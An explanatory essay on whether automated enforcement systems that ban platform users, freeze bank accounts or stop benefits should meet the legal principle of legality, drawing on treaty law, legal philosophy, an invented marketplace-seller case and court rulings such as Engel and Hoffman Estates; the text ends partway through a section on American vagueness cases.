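# Should AI systems that sanction people follow the principle of legality?

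## What the principle of legality requires and how AI systems impose sanctions

The principle of legality requires an authority to punish people only under rules that were public, precise and in force when those people acted. It comes from criminal law, where lawyers know it by the maxim *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege* ("no crime and no punishment without law"). For most of the principle's history, the authority was a state with courts and prisons. Today online platforms ban users, banks freeze accounts and welfare agencies stop benefits with the help of automated systems, often under policies much vaguer than a criminal code. An AI enforcer is an automated system that decides, or largely decides, whether a person has broken a rule and what the consequence should be. A sanction is a burden imposed on a person for supposed wrongdoing. Whether the principle should govern AI enforcers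 depends partly on what it requires and partly on how these systems get from a rule to a sanction.

### Four demands on a rule that punishes

Roman and medieval law had only traces of the principle. Kreß (2010), in *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege*, dates its full form to the Enlightenment, when writers such as Montesquieu and Beccaria wanted to confine judges to applying what a legislature had enacted. The German jurist Feuerbach coined the Latin maxim. French revolutionaries included the principle in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, and it became Article 1 of the Bavarian Penal Code of 1813, which Feuerbach heavily influenced. Two twentieth-century regimes deliberately abandoned it. The Soviet codes of the 1920s let judges punish "socially dangerous acts" by loose analogy, and in 1935 the National Socialists amended the German code so that courts could punish acts that offended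 "sound popular feeling".

After 1945, governments wrote the principle into human rights treaties. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars a conviction for an act that was not an offence under national or international law when the person did it. It also bars a heavier penalty than the one that applied at that time. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), states may not suspend this guarantee even in wartime. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) has nearly the same wording, but adds a right to the lighter penalty if the law later reduces the penalty.

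The classic principle of legality has four requirements, and the plainest is that the rule be public. Kreß lists a *written* rule instead. International law does not require a written rule, because common-law countries recognise crimes that judges developed, but the rule is still expected to be published. The standard example of a ruler who violated this requirement is the emperor Caligula. Sohoni (2013), in *Notice and the New Deal*, repeats Suetonius's story that Caligula posted his laws in tiny writing in a corner so that nobody could copy them.

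The rule must also be precise. A person should be able to work out from its wording, if need be with a lawyer and the courts' earlier rulings, which acts will make them liable and to what penalty. The European Court accepts that many laws are somewhat vague and that some cases will be doubtful, so long as the rule is clear in the large majority of cases. It held, for example, that a French supermarket manager with proper legal advice should have seen the risk of prosecution for selling medicinal products unlawfully. According to Sohoni, American courts test economic regulation and civil penalties for vagueness less strictly than criminal laws, and are strictest with rules that threaten free speech.

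The rule must also predate the act, so an authority must judge an act by the rules in force when the person did it. This norm of non-retroactivity applies to the offence and the penalty but mostly not to procedure, so a legislature may lengthen a limitation period that is still running. Judges may also clarify an existing offence from case to case, as long as the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it.

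Finally, a judge may not extend a rule by analogy to a person's detriment. Turkish courts once sent a publisher to prison under a provision that applied to editors-in-chief, and the European Court cites the case as an example of a penalty by analogy. Although a publisher resembles an editor in many ways, legality forbids punishing someone merely because their case resembles one the rule covers.

Both treaties bind states, and both guarantees concern criminal offences, so a marketplace that bans a seller under a very vague policy violates neither. Holding AI enforcers to the principle of legality therefore mostly means extending it beyond criminal law enforced by states, whether by statute, by contract or as a matter of ethics.

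### Notice of the rule and notice of the decision

A person who protests "I had no notice" may mean notice of the rule or notice of the decision. Notice of the rule is part of legality, and means telling people before they act what the authority forbids and what the penalty is. Telling a sanctioned person which rule they broke, on what facts, and how to appeal is notice of the decision, which belongs to due process, the law of fair procedure. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers the two in neighbouring articles. Article 14 gives an accused person the right to learn promptly and in detail what the charge is, and Article 15 is the legality clause.

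Clear rules set in advance and explanations of sanctions can exist without each other. A platform could publish an exact list of banned items, then close an account for selling one of them without explaining why. A bank could send a customer a letter with the facts and an appeal form, but base the sanction on a rule it wrote the day before.

People confuse the two partly because of American vocabulary. Sohoni uses "due process notice" to mean the notice *of the law* that the US Constitution requires, and includes vagueness, retroactivity and lenity (the canon of reading unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour) under that term. The same constitutional clause also requires procedural notice, which comes with a hearing before a judge, as the National Constitution Center's *Let's Be Clear* describes. European writers group these ideas in other ways. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial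 Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, treats foreseeable norms, stated reasons and effective redress as parts of a single system for restraining power. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025), in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, use "legality" for the broad idea that public authorities must act under the law, and put foreseeability under a separate heading, "legal certainty".

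Another, more practical cause is that when a rule is vague, the letter announcing the sanction is the first place a person could find out what the rule meant, so improving the letter seems to fix the rule. A better letter may well help the person with later acts, but it comes too late for the act already sanctioned.

### From the published rule to the appeal

An automated sanction has seven steps: a published rule, operating criteria, a model score, a threshold, the sanction, notice of the decision, and an appeal. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has described parts of its process. Most of its removals of posts and accounts are automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Its *How review teams work* describes thousands of human reviewers who handle the cases that the technology misses or that need more input. The human share of the work is shrinking, and PYMNTS's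 *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* quotes Meta's plan to give AI more of the repetitive work, along with areas such as scams where offenders keep changing tactics.

In an invented case, a woman sells refurbished sewing machines through an online marketplace. When a nearby school closes, she buys its whole stock of machines and sells eleven in one weekend, though she normally sells two a month. That same week, she changes banks and logs in from her sister's house. On Monday she cannot get into her account, and the marketplace has emailed her citing "suspicious activity".

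The published rule is one line in the terms of service she accepted when she signed up, which says the company may restrict any account that shows suspicious activity. The rule was public and in force, but it doesn't say what conduct is prohibited. Unlike "fraud", which names something a seller does, "suspicious" describes how her conduct looks to someone else, and she can't know to whom. In effect, the company has substituted the signals it uses to detect violations for the definition of a violation that the rule should contain.

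Software cannot apply the word "suspicious" until somebody turns it into internal instructions, training labels and thresholds. Public law has the same difficulty. Guintchev and colleagues point out that when a legal text is ambiguous or leaves something open, the coder ends up choosing an interpretation. Their example is an EU regulation on truck drivers' hours, which digital tachographs are meant to compute. Although the regulation defines terms like "driving time", the complexities of computing such rules have led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany.

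Guintchev and colleagues wrote about conventional programs, where an expert can read the coder's choice in the code. That choice is harder to find in a learned system, because much of it is in the training examples. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* explains that platforms train classifiers, models that sort material into categories, on datasets of content that breaks their policies. Suppose the marketplace's reviewers labelled as fraudulent most of last year's accounts where a burst of sales followed a change of bank. For a classifier trained on those labels, that pattern would be a large part of what counts as "suspicious", though nobody wrote it down as a rule.

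American courts object to vague laws because they trap the innocent and because they invite arbitrary enforcement. Detailed internal operating criteria can reduce arbitrary enforcement even if no seller ever sees them, but they don't help a seller who wants to comply. Robinson draws a related distinction in criminal law theory, arguing in *Fair Notice and Fair Adjudication* that the legality of rules and the legality of adjudication are separate principles, and that courts should apply doctrines such as vagueness differently to each.

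The model then uses the seller's data to produce a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reflects how closely her account resembles those that reviewers labelled as fraud. If the published rule forbade fraud, this resemblance would be evidence that she broke it, and if she had not, she would be a false positive. Under a rule against suspicious activity, the resemblance comes close to being the offence itself. It is then hard to say what would make her innocent, and sanctioning her is uncomfortably close to punishment by analogy.

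A score alone does nothing until someone sets a threshold. In Meta's *How enforcement technology works* these are separate systems: a model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and other software determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human. In the simplest design the marketplace locks an account when

score ≥ threshold.

Suppose that a system locks 200 accounts a week at a threshold of 0.90, 20 of them belonging to honest sellers, and 600 at a threshold of 0.80, 180 of them belonging to honest sellers. Lowering the threshold catches 240 more fraudsters a week and locks out 160 more honest sellers, including the sewing-machine woman. Whether she has "shown suspicious activity" depends on the threshold, which an analyst can change without changing the published rule.

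The rule is also vague about the sanction. "May restrict" could mean a warning, a hold on payouts, a lock or permanent closure, and a table inside the enforcement software determines which score leads to which sanction. Here the software locks the account and holds £3,100 of her money, with no end date. Legality traditionally covers penalties as well as offences, although Kreß calls the international standard on penalties "very relaxed" because it requires only that the sentence not exceed what the law allowed at the time. If a rule set no maximum, no sanction would fail even that test.

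The email announcing the decision only repeats the phrase from the terms of service. It could have listed the new bank account, the strange login and the eleven sales, which would have finally shown what the rule meant. Guintchev and colleagues write that public administrations in this position must give the legal basis, the relevant facts, and how those facts led to the decision, so that the person can contest it. A score alone provides none of this, and companies have a reason to withhold even what they know, since a list of signals would also help fraudsters.

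So she appeals without knowing what the problem is. She uploads her passport because she guesses that her identity is in doubt, when the receipt from the school would have helped. A reviewer looks at the flags and an internal guideline and decides, which settles what "suspicious" means in her case. The decision may also change what the word means for other people. Meta's technology learns from reviewers' final decisions, and a marketplace that works the same way would feed the outcome of her appeal back into the operating criteria.

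Courts also give vague words their meaning one case at a time, and the European Court accepts vague statutes partly for that reason. But it checks whether the case law was accessible, and a person can look it up or pay a lawyer to do so. The marketplace's reviewers may build up an equally rich body of precedent, but no seller can read it.

### Bans, freezes and stopped benefits

The seller's lock was both a ban and a freeze, since it kept her out and held her money. Usually the two occur separately. A private company imposes a ban under its contract with a user, and the harm varies enormously. Someone who posts holiday pictures loses an evening or two setting up elsewhere, while a trader may lose a livelihood. A ban is also the measure that looks most like punishment, because it follows an alleged breach, often has no end date and carries blame. A company can still describe it as protection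 for other users, and sometimes that is the better description.

Banks are private too, but the law requires them to watch for money laundering, so many freezes result indirectly from state requirements. A freeze can cause a rent payment to fail within days. Its stated purpose is to keep money from moving while staff check the account, which makes it a precaution, and courts often decline to treat even severe precautions as penalties. The longer the check lasts, the less convincing that label becomes, and a freeze that ends with the account closed and no explanation is hard to tell from a ban.

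Public authorities provide benefits, and human rights law binds them directly. The economic and social covenant of 1966 also recognises a right to social security. Stopping a benefit can be the harshest measure of all because it falls on people with little or no savings, but it is not always a punishment. A claimant whose income rises above the limit has done nothing wrong and is simply ineligible. Cutting a benefit because the claimant missed an appointment is a sanction in the full sense, and so is adding a fine to a repayment. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a system infers from mismatched records that a claimant hid earnings and the agency demands the money back. Repayment alone only restores the earlier position, but the allegation of hiding earnings makes the demand more like a sanction.

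Punishments are therefore not always the most severe sanctions. A troll who loses a throwaway account has received something very like a punishment but barely notices. A parent whose benefit stops over a wrong income figure has not formally been punished but cannot buy food. If the principle of legality applied only to punishments, as it does in criminal law, it would more readily protect the troll than the parent.

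## Arguments for and against applying legality to AI enforcers

Whether legality should protect the parent as well as the troll depends on what the principle is for. If its only purpose is to restrain criminal courts, it has no place in a welfare office or an online marketplace. Legal philosophers have mostly given it broader purposes. They usually write about the rule of law, the ideal that people in power should act under settled public rules, and legality in punishment is one part of that ideal. They argue that governing by such rules lets people plan their lives, respects them as agents who can follow reasons, and limits arbitrary power.

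### Why the rule should come first

Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, held that a free government binds itself by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan accordingly. He compared such rules to signposts, and contrasted them with orders about which road to take. Only the individual knows her own circumstances, and she can't make much use of that knowledge if she can't predict what the state will do. In a 1977 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the philosopher Joseph Raz similarly argued that respecting dignity means treating people as "persons capable of planning and plotting their future".

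This argument applies almost unchanged to AI enforcers. Losing an account disrupts a seller's plans in the same way whether a clerk or a classifier locks it, and whether the clerk works for a ministry or a company. A model could be easier to plan around than a clerk, because it tends to treat similar accounts alike until somebody retrains it. But that consistency helps only people who know about it. It didn't help the seller of sewing machines, who had no idea that changing banks counted against her.

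Hayek's position is puzzling, though, because he wanted to protect people from legal surprises but accepted commercial ones, such as a competitor ruining the seller's plans overnight by halving his prices. Kogelmann (2026) answers by basing the good life on creativity, as John Stuart Mill did, rather than on planning. Stable law and free markets are then both valuable because creative people need both. This change matters for AI enforcers because many fraud filters flag departures from a usual pattern. Buying up a closing school's sewing machines was enterprising, but it also made the account look odd. A vague ban on "suspicious activity" discourages honest people from doing unusual things.

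Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected to secret and retroactive laws for reasons beyond the plans they upset. His book *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists eight demands: rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, stable and possible to obey, and officials should apply them as announced. Fuller thought that governing by rules commits a ruler to the view that people can understand a rule and answer for breaking it. In his view, judging someone by an unpublished or later rule shows indifference to that capacity. The Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"* reproduces a passage in which he adds that once a ruler abandons this view of people, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him".

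Fuller's complaint still applies when a model decides, even though software can't insult anybody, because people decide whether to deploy the software and what to publish. A marketplace that locks accounts because they resemble other accounts, without saying what sellers must not do, treats its sellers as risks to manage. That can be harmless when the action implies nothing about the customer's character, as with a twenty-minute hold on a payment after a strange login. It becomes insulting when the company also blames the customer, by telling her she violated its policies and keeping her money.

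Fuller's argument is therefore strongest for sanctions that carry blame, while the planning argument gets stronger as the loss grows. The parent whose benefit stops over a wrong income figure has a strong claim under the planning argument, whatever the agency calls the measure. The troll with the throwaway account has lost almost nothing, but Fuller would still say the platform wronged him if it banned him under a rule it made up afterwards.

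Fuller's idea also applies beyond written rules. DBx (2021), a blogger at Café Hayek, quotes his view that a government must respect the justified expectations it creates in situations that no announced rule covers. Suppose a marketplace lets people sell antique knives for six years, then closes their accounts under an unchanged rule against "dangerous goods". The rule was public and in force throughout, but the sellers had learned from the marketplace's behaviour that knives were allowed.

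The argument about arbitrary power goes back at least to 1689, when John Locke contrasted settled, published laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". He feared that people would be subject to somebody's sudden will. A trained model has no sudden will, but an analyst can still change its threshold on a whim. Automation takes discretion away from hundreds of reviewers, some of them tired or prejudiced, and gives much of it to the few people who choose the labels and thresholds. That may be an improvement, but it also means that a single unexplained choice can affect every account at once.

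This last argument is harder to extend to companies. Raz (2018), in *The Law's Own Virtue*, ties the avoidance of arbitrary government to a requirement that government action show an intention to protect and advance the interests of the governed. A marketplace has no such general duty to its sellers and may openly operate for profit. Sellers can still make the narrower complaint that the company announced rules, invited people to build businesses on them, and then acted on something else.

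### Bans as contract terms

A company's lawyer would object that a ban ends a business relationship and is no more a punishment than a café owner's refusal to serve a customer. The user accepted terms that let the company close any account. On this view, states need special restraint because they can imprison people and are hard to leave. A company can do much less to people, and it has a legitimate interest in choosing whom it deals with.

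Hayek argued that the rule of law requires more than a statute authorising everything officials do, because a statute could authorise a board to do whatever it pleased. All the board's acts would then be legal, but no rules would bind them. A clause that lets a company suspend accounts "at its sole discretion" gives the company the same kind of power by contract. The clause may well make a ban lawful, but users can't learn from it what they must avoid doing, and it leaves open whether a decent company would use the power that way.

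Nicolas Suzor, an Australian legal scholar, made the case in favor in *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018). He argued that because platforms govern their users, people should judge them by rule-of-law values, including consent, transparency, equal and stable rules, and fair enforcement. He assessed the terms of service of 14 major social media platforms against those values and concluded that they did poorly. He thought contract law offered little help because those values are not part of it.

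Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that platforms govern but is less hopeful about what rulebooks can achieve. Published rules and court-like appeals can make a company's use of power more acceptable without showing why that company should hold the power. Rulebooks can also mislead. If a platform published forty careful pages but applied different criteria in practice, users would be worse off than under an honest one-line policy, because they would rely on the published rules.

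The contract objection is still persuasive for small communities. It would be unreasonable to require a forum with sixty members to publish rules on tiresome behaviour before expelling someone for it, and that person can start another forum the same evening. Abiri would reserve the heaviest requirements for systems that meaningfully affect speech, opportunity or legal outcomes, and a similar scale seems right for legality. The marketplace belongs among the systems with the heaviest requirements because people earn their living there. It also kept £3,100 of the seller's money, which goes beyond declining to do business with her.

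### What vague standards are good for

Lawyers call a numerical speed limit a rule and a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed a standard. Standards cover cases nobody foresaw. A list of banned frauds from ten years ago would have missed callers who imitate a relative's voice with AI. A platform that had to wait for a new rule before acting on each new kind of fraud would always act late.

Most of this problem can be avoided because a rule can be precise without listing every technique. A rule against deceiving people to get their money covers the cloned voice, and it is clear enough in the large majority of cases, which is all the European Court requires of a criminal statute. If a harm is new, a platform can remove the material and publish a rule the same day, then penalise anyone who breaks the rule afterwards. The first offenders escape a sanction, but this is usually tolerable because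 legality limits what the platform does to the person and doesn't require it to leave the harmful post up.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) summarises the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's less obvious defence of standards, which is that unclear law can make people think. Shiffrin deliberately takes a hard example, traffic, where nearly everyone wants crisp rules. She points to "shared space" streets, where planners remove markings and signals so that drivers look at the pedestrians instead of relying on a green light. She cites evidence that this can reduce speeds and accidents.

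Shiffrin's example works because the driver can see a child near the kerb and understand why slowing down is sensible. A seller who wonders what "suspicious" means can't reason this way, because the answer depends on how someone else labelled the training data. Thinking harder will only make her better at guessing the labels, or more timid. Members can reason about a standard such as "be considerate to other members", so Shiffrin's argument supports standards of that kind, especially if the enforcer responds to doubtful cases with a warning.

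Hayek blamed words like "fair" and "reasonable" for the decline of the rule of law, but he later became less strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he acknowledged in the 1970s that written rules often imperfectly capture the norms people already follow.

### Gaming the rule and hiding the signals

Precise rules also help cheats. If the marketplace announces that it holds the payouts of any new account with more than £1,000 of sales in a week, fraudsters will stop at £990. Fraud teams rightly take this objection very seriously.

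Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms. The public hears only conduct rules, such as "do not steal", while the officials hear only decision rules, such as "acquit a thief who acted under a serious threat". The law could then excuse people who gave in to threats without encouraging anyone else to give in. Real legal systems can't fully separate the two audiences, but Dan-Cohen argued that criminal law does partly separate them.

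An AI enforcer could use the same division. The marketplace would publish the conduct rule that sellers must not take money for goods they don't intend to send. It would keep secret that a new bank account, an unfamiliar login and a burst of sales together trigger a review. An honest seller doesn't need to know those signals to obey the rule, so hiding them doesn't deprive her of a fair chance to comply, and to that extent legality allows secret detection methods.

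This arrangement is easy to abuse, however. One test is whether a person who sets off every signal can clear herself by showing that she kept the rule. The signals served only as evidence of fraud if the sewing-machine seller gets her account back once she produces the receipt from the school. But if the company keeps her locked out because her score is still high, it is enforcing a rule against changing banks during a busy week, and it should have told her about that rule.

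Dan-Cohen's example also differs from fraud detection because its hidden rule about threats is lenient. People who discover that rule find that the law treats them better than they expected, whereas a hidden fraud threshold can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Keeping the signals secret is therefore much easier to defend if a flagged person learns enough to answer the accusation, which may mean revealing some of the signals to her. However, the law sometimes forbids banks to give that explanation.

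Sometimes a numerical limit defines the offence. A social network that suspends people for sending "too many" friend requests can't call its limit a detection method, because sending too many requests is what it forbids. It could publish a safe number, say 20 a day, and keep secret the higher number at which it starts looking for spam. Spammers would then send 20 a day, but that isn't a troubling kind of gaming, because the network has said 20 is acceptable. If 20 is still a nuisance, the network should publish a lower number.

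### The price of precision

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes rules from standards by when the authority works out what the law requires. With a rule, it does so before people act, while with a standard, much of that work comes afterwards, in each case. Precise rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and are harder for people to predict. The more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for a rule.

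Take an invented marketplace again. A careful definition of forbidden conduct costs it £60,000 in research, legal advice and testing, after which human reviewers spend £1 per case applying it. The vague line about suspicious activity costs £2,000 to write and £5 per case to interpret. For N cases the totals in pounds are:

precise rule: 60,000 + 1 × N

vague rule: 2,000 + 5 × N

The two cost the same at N = 58,000 ÷ 4, or 14,500 cases. With 2,000 cases the precise rule is a waste of money, because it costs £62,000 and the alternative costs £12,000. With 100,000 cases the precise rule costs £160,000 and the alternative costs £502,000.

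If a model interprets the rules, at 1p per case under the precise rule and 2p under the vague one, the precise rule saves a penny per case instead of £4, and the break-even point rises to 5.8 million cases. On these figures, a company with cheap AI has hardly any financial reason to write a precise rule.

But those figures omit the costs to sellers, and Kaplow includes the costs to people who try to comply. If the marketplace has 100,000 sellers and the vague rule costs each of them £3 a year more than the precise one in time, advice and honest sales they don't dare make, the total is £300,000 a year, more than five times the extra drafting cost. Cheap interpretation inside the company does not reduce this cost, and the company may never notice it because it falls on sellers.

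Models could lower that cost if companies used them differently. The marketplace could let a seller ask in advance whether eleven machines in a weekend would be a problem, and promise to honour the answer. It could also have a model go through old cases, find where reviewers disagreed about the vague line, and draft a definition that settles those cases. If that cut the drafting cost to £6,000, the break-even point would drop from 5.8 million cases to 400,000. Cheap AI makes both vague and precise rules cheaper, so cost alone doesn't favour vague rules.

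### Machine-made directives and ambiguity collapse

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that lawmakers will state only a general aim, and that machines will turn it into a precise instruction for each situation, which they call a microdirective. A driver, for example, would see a speed limit that a machine had calculated for her, the road and the weather, instead of having to interpret "reasonable speed" or obey a fixed limit.

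This could have helped the sewing-machine seller a great deal. Before the weekend, her screen might have read, "Verify your new bank account before you sell more than six items, or we will hold your payouts." She would have verified it and gone on selling. She never got such a precise instruction from the terms of service before she acted.

Yet a personal limit looks much like an order about which road to take, which Hayek contrasted with a signpost. The seller knows what she may do this weekend, but not what her limit will be in March, when she has to decide whether to rent a workshop. Her neighbour may have a different limit, and neither can easily tell whether the difference reflects risk or favouritism. Personal instructions can tell people in advance whether each act is allowed and still leave them unable to plan a year ahead.

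The prediction also assumes that the general aim has a settled meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model is given a term with several legitimate meanings and returns only one of them. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if someone specifies emotional harm, it remains unclear how much is enough. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case under that wording, and a yes or no from the model would hide the choice between interpretations.

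Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time. But a court that does so is identifiable, gives reasons, and is usually subject to review by a higher court. A model does so at enormous scale, often without any of these safeguards. Different models often interpret the same principle differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be no more reassured if better models converged, since agreement could give the impression of a single correct reading where reasonable people still differ.

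Casey and Niblett's proposal seems strongest where people agree on the goal and can measure it. Reducing road deaths comes fairly close, though someone must still decide how many minutes of travel time a small reduction in risk is worth. "Keep discussion civil" is far from meeting these conditions. A machine that issues precise directives about civility must first define it, and defining it is a large part of making the law.

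Ambiguity collapse is only partly a problem for legality, because precision requires someone to settle on a reading eventually. The harm comes from the model settling on one after people have acted, and where they can't see it. If a platform had its model write out its reading of "harassment", published that text, and applied it only to later posts, this would mostly resolve the complaint about notice. People could still object that the platform had no right to choose the reading, but that objection is about who makes the rules.

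Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a safeguard in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case back to the people who write the policy, because the wording probably needs work. Legality suggests that the user should not be sanctioned in the meantime. If her guilt depends on which paraphrase the model read, the policy didn't give her fair notice. American courts similarly favor defendants when they apply lenity to ambiguous criminal statutes.

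### Errors that no single case reveals

Evelyn Douek, a scholar of online speech, objects instead to treating platforms as courts. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that most discussion of moderation assumes a stylised picture in which a hierarchy of moderators applies legislation-like rules to one post after another. Regulators who hold that picture think the best remedy is to give each user more procedural rights. But as a discussion of the article on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes, case-by-case review misses systemic failures. An earlier paper, *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), argues that moderation at scale always involves mistakes, so platforms and regulators have to decide which kinds and how many they can accept.

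Reviewing individual appeals can miss a rise in the overall error rate, as the marketplace example shows. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the share of locked accounts belonging to honest sellers from one in ten to three in ten, or 180 sellers a week. If 30 of those 180 appeal and all of them win, the appeals desk will have decided every case correctly, but 150 honest sellers will still be locked out. Nobody could tell from the 30 files that lowering the threshold had tripled the share of mistakes. Somebody would have to check a random sample of all the locked accounts to find that out.

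Much of this criticism applies to notice of the decision and to appeals. Legality works at the level of the system, because a clearer rule affects everyone. It also makes Douek's kind of oversight possible. An auditor who wants to count false positives must first know what would make a sanction wrong. She can check whether buyers received their goods if the rule prohibits fraud, but she has almost nothing to check if it prohibits suspicious activity, and the system's error rate could then be zero by definition.

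Still, Douek is right that rules alone aren't enough. A platform could publish an excellent definition of fraud, apply it only to later conduct, and still lock out honest sellers three times in ten because its detection is bad. Legality does little to prevent that failure. The European Union requires platforms to assess the risks of their systems as a whole, and duties of that kind come closer to addressing it. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder, 2024) examines these duties.

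### If every breach is caught

The last worry arises even when the rules are precise and public, if the AI enforcer almost never misses a breach. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects the superhuman enforcement capacities of AI agents both to strengthen and to undermine institutions that depend on the rule of law. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that no emperor ever had such absolute authority as a programmer has over the world inside a program. That comparison applies more widely as more of life runs through software.

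Lawmakers usually set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will not be caught. If a £100 fine reaches 2 per cent of drivers who break a minor parking rule, each breach costs £2 on average. With cameras that catch everyone, each breach costs £100, so the law has become fifty times harsher without any change in its wording. A driver who had read the rule would have known the maximum penalty, so the change does not violate the classic principle of legality. Fuller's point about expectations suggests there is still a problem, and a fair authority would announce the change beforehand and probably cut the fine.

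Perfect enforcement also removes the leniency that human enforcers can show. A police officer can let off a man who is driving his wife to hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis, who defended official discretion partly because it can do justice in the individual case. Precise rules make this worse by creating many trivial breaches that a machine would punish but a person would ignore.

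Legality forbids sanctions without a rule, but it doesn't require a sanction for every breach. An AI enforcer bound by legality could still waive sanctions for first offences, and its operators could publish that policy. Hayek would have been uneasy with this, because he wanted rules to apply without exception even where the result seemed unjust. But he wanted this so that people could predict what others would do, and an exception that everyone knows about doesn't prevent that.

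Legality helps least when software prevents the act. If a filter blocks a post before it appears, or a payment system refuses a transfer, there is nobody to punish. This is close to what Fuller meant by acting upon people without judging them. A driver who thinks a speed limit is absurd can break it and argue her case before a magistrate, but a writer whose post is blocked has broken no rule and received no sanction, so she can't appeal to the principle of legality even if the filter misclassified her post.

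## Court rulings on automated decisions by public authorities

Judges have had to decide how far the principle of legality, or something like it, extends beyond the criminal courts, mostly in cases about state action. They ask whether a measure was really a punishment, whether a rule was too vague to apply, or whether an agency acted on undisclosed criteria, though they rarely use the phrase "principle of legality".

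### When a fine counts as criminal

Article 7 of the European Convention covers only criminal offences, so a government could avoid it by calling its punishments something else. The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in 1976, when Dutch soldiers complained about punishments that the Netherlands classed as disciplinary. Police Human Rights Resources' *Engel and Others v. The Netherlands* reproduces a passage in which the court noted that classing an offence as criminal makes both Article 6, on fair trials, and Article 7 apply. A state that could freely choose how to class an offence could therefore avoid both articles.

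The European Court of Human Rights gives "criminal" its own meaning. Under the Engel criteria, it considers how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence, and the severity of the penalty the person risks. According to the court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2025), an offence counts as criminal if national law classifies it that way. If national law does not, either the nature of the offence or the severity of the penalty can still be enough. The court is more likely to treat an offence as criminal if the rule binds everybody, if its purpose is to punish or deter, or if a public body with statutory powers enforces it.

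The size of a penalty does not by itself determine whether the court treats it as criminal. The court treated a modest Turkish fine for failing to declare employment, a social-security offence, as criminal, and did the same with a Finnish tax surcharge of 10 per cent. It did not treat striking an Austrian lawyer off the register as criminal, partly because the rule applied only to members of a profession. It reached the same conclusion about the dismissal of a judge.

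On this approach, an automated system that adds a £50 penalty to a claimant's repayment for hidden earnings probably imposes a criminal penalty, while one that only demands the money back probably doesn't, because the court distinguishes punishment from compensation. Stopping the parent's benefit over a wrong income figure isn't a criminal penalty either. A marketplace ban meets almost none of the court's factors for a criminal penalty, since a private company is applying its own contract to its own sellers. The court has put even the disciplinary tribunals of sports federations outside the criminal category.

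Fair-trial guarantees also apply less strictly to tax surcharges and minor traffic offences than to traditional crimes. In *The Engel criteria in the 21st century*, Goss accuses the court of "irrational flexibility and deference" in its recent use of the criteria. If he is right, agencies and claimants can't easily predict which automated fines will count as criminal, and therefore when the right to predictable law applies.

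### The American test for vague laws

American courts test civil rules as well as criminal laws for vagueness. The standard wording of their two objections to vague laws comes from *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, a 1972 case about noisy demonstrations near schools: such laws trap the innocent, and they invite arbitrary enforcement by leaving basic policy choices to police officers, judges and juries. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the US Supreme Court quoted both objections and explained when courts should apply them less strictly.

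An Illinois village required shops to buy a $150 licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", with fines of up to $500 a day for breaches. The owner of Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery, pipes and rolling papers, asked the village attorney which goods the ordinance covered. The attorney advised him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". He removed key chains, earrings and glove stretchers along with the pipes, and Flipside then sued the village.

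The court upheld the ordinance. Flipside admitted selling "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette, and a shop that a rule clearly covers can't complain that the rule is unclear for other people. The court also said it tolerates more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, because businesses can study the rules before they act and may be able to ask the authorities what a rule means. It tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because unclear civil penalties do less damage.

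These reasons don't fit many automated decisions well. Flipside's owner could ask an attorney what the ordinance meant, but a claimant facing a risk model may find that the clerk doesn't know what raises the score either. The leniency towards civil penalties also didn't decide the case, because the village had conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal" and the court found it clear enough even for a criminal law.

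In *Sessions v. Dimaya*, the federal government sought to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident, for a "crime of violence" after he was convicted of burglary in California. The statute required judges to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and decide whether it carried a substantial risk of physical force. The government argued that courts should strike down a vague law with civil consequences only if it was "unintelligible". The US Supreme Court disagreed in 2018 and struck the clause down. Four justices applied the stricter test used for criminal laws because deportation is a grave penalty.

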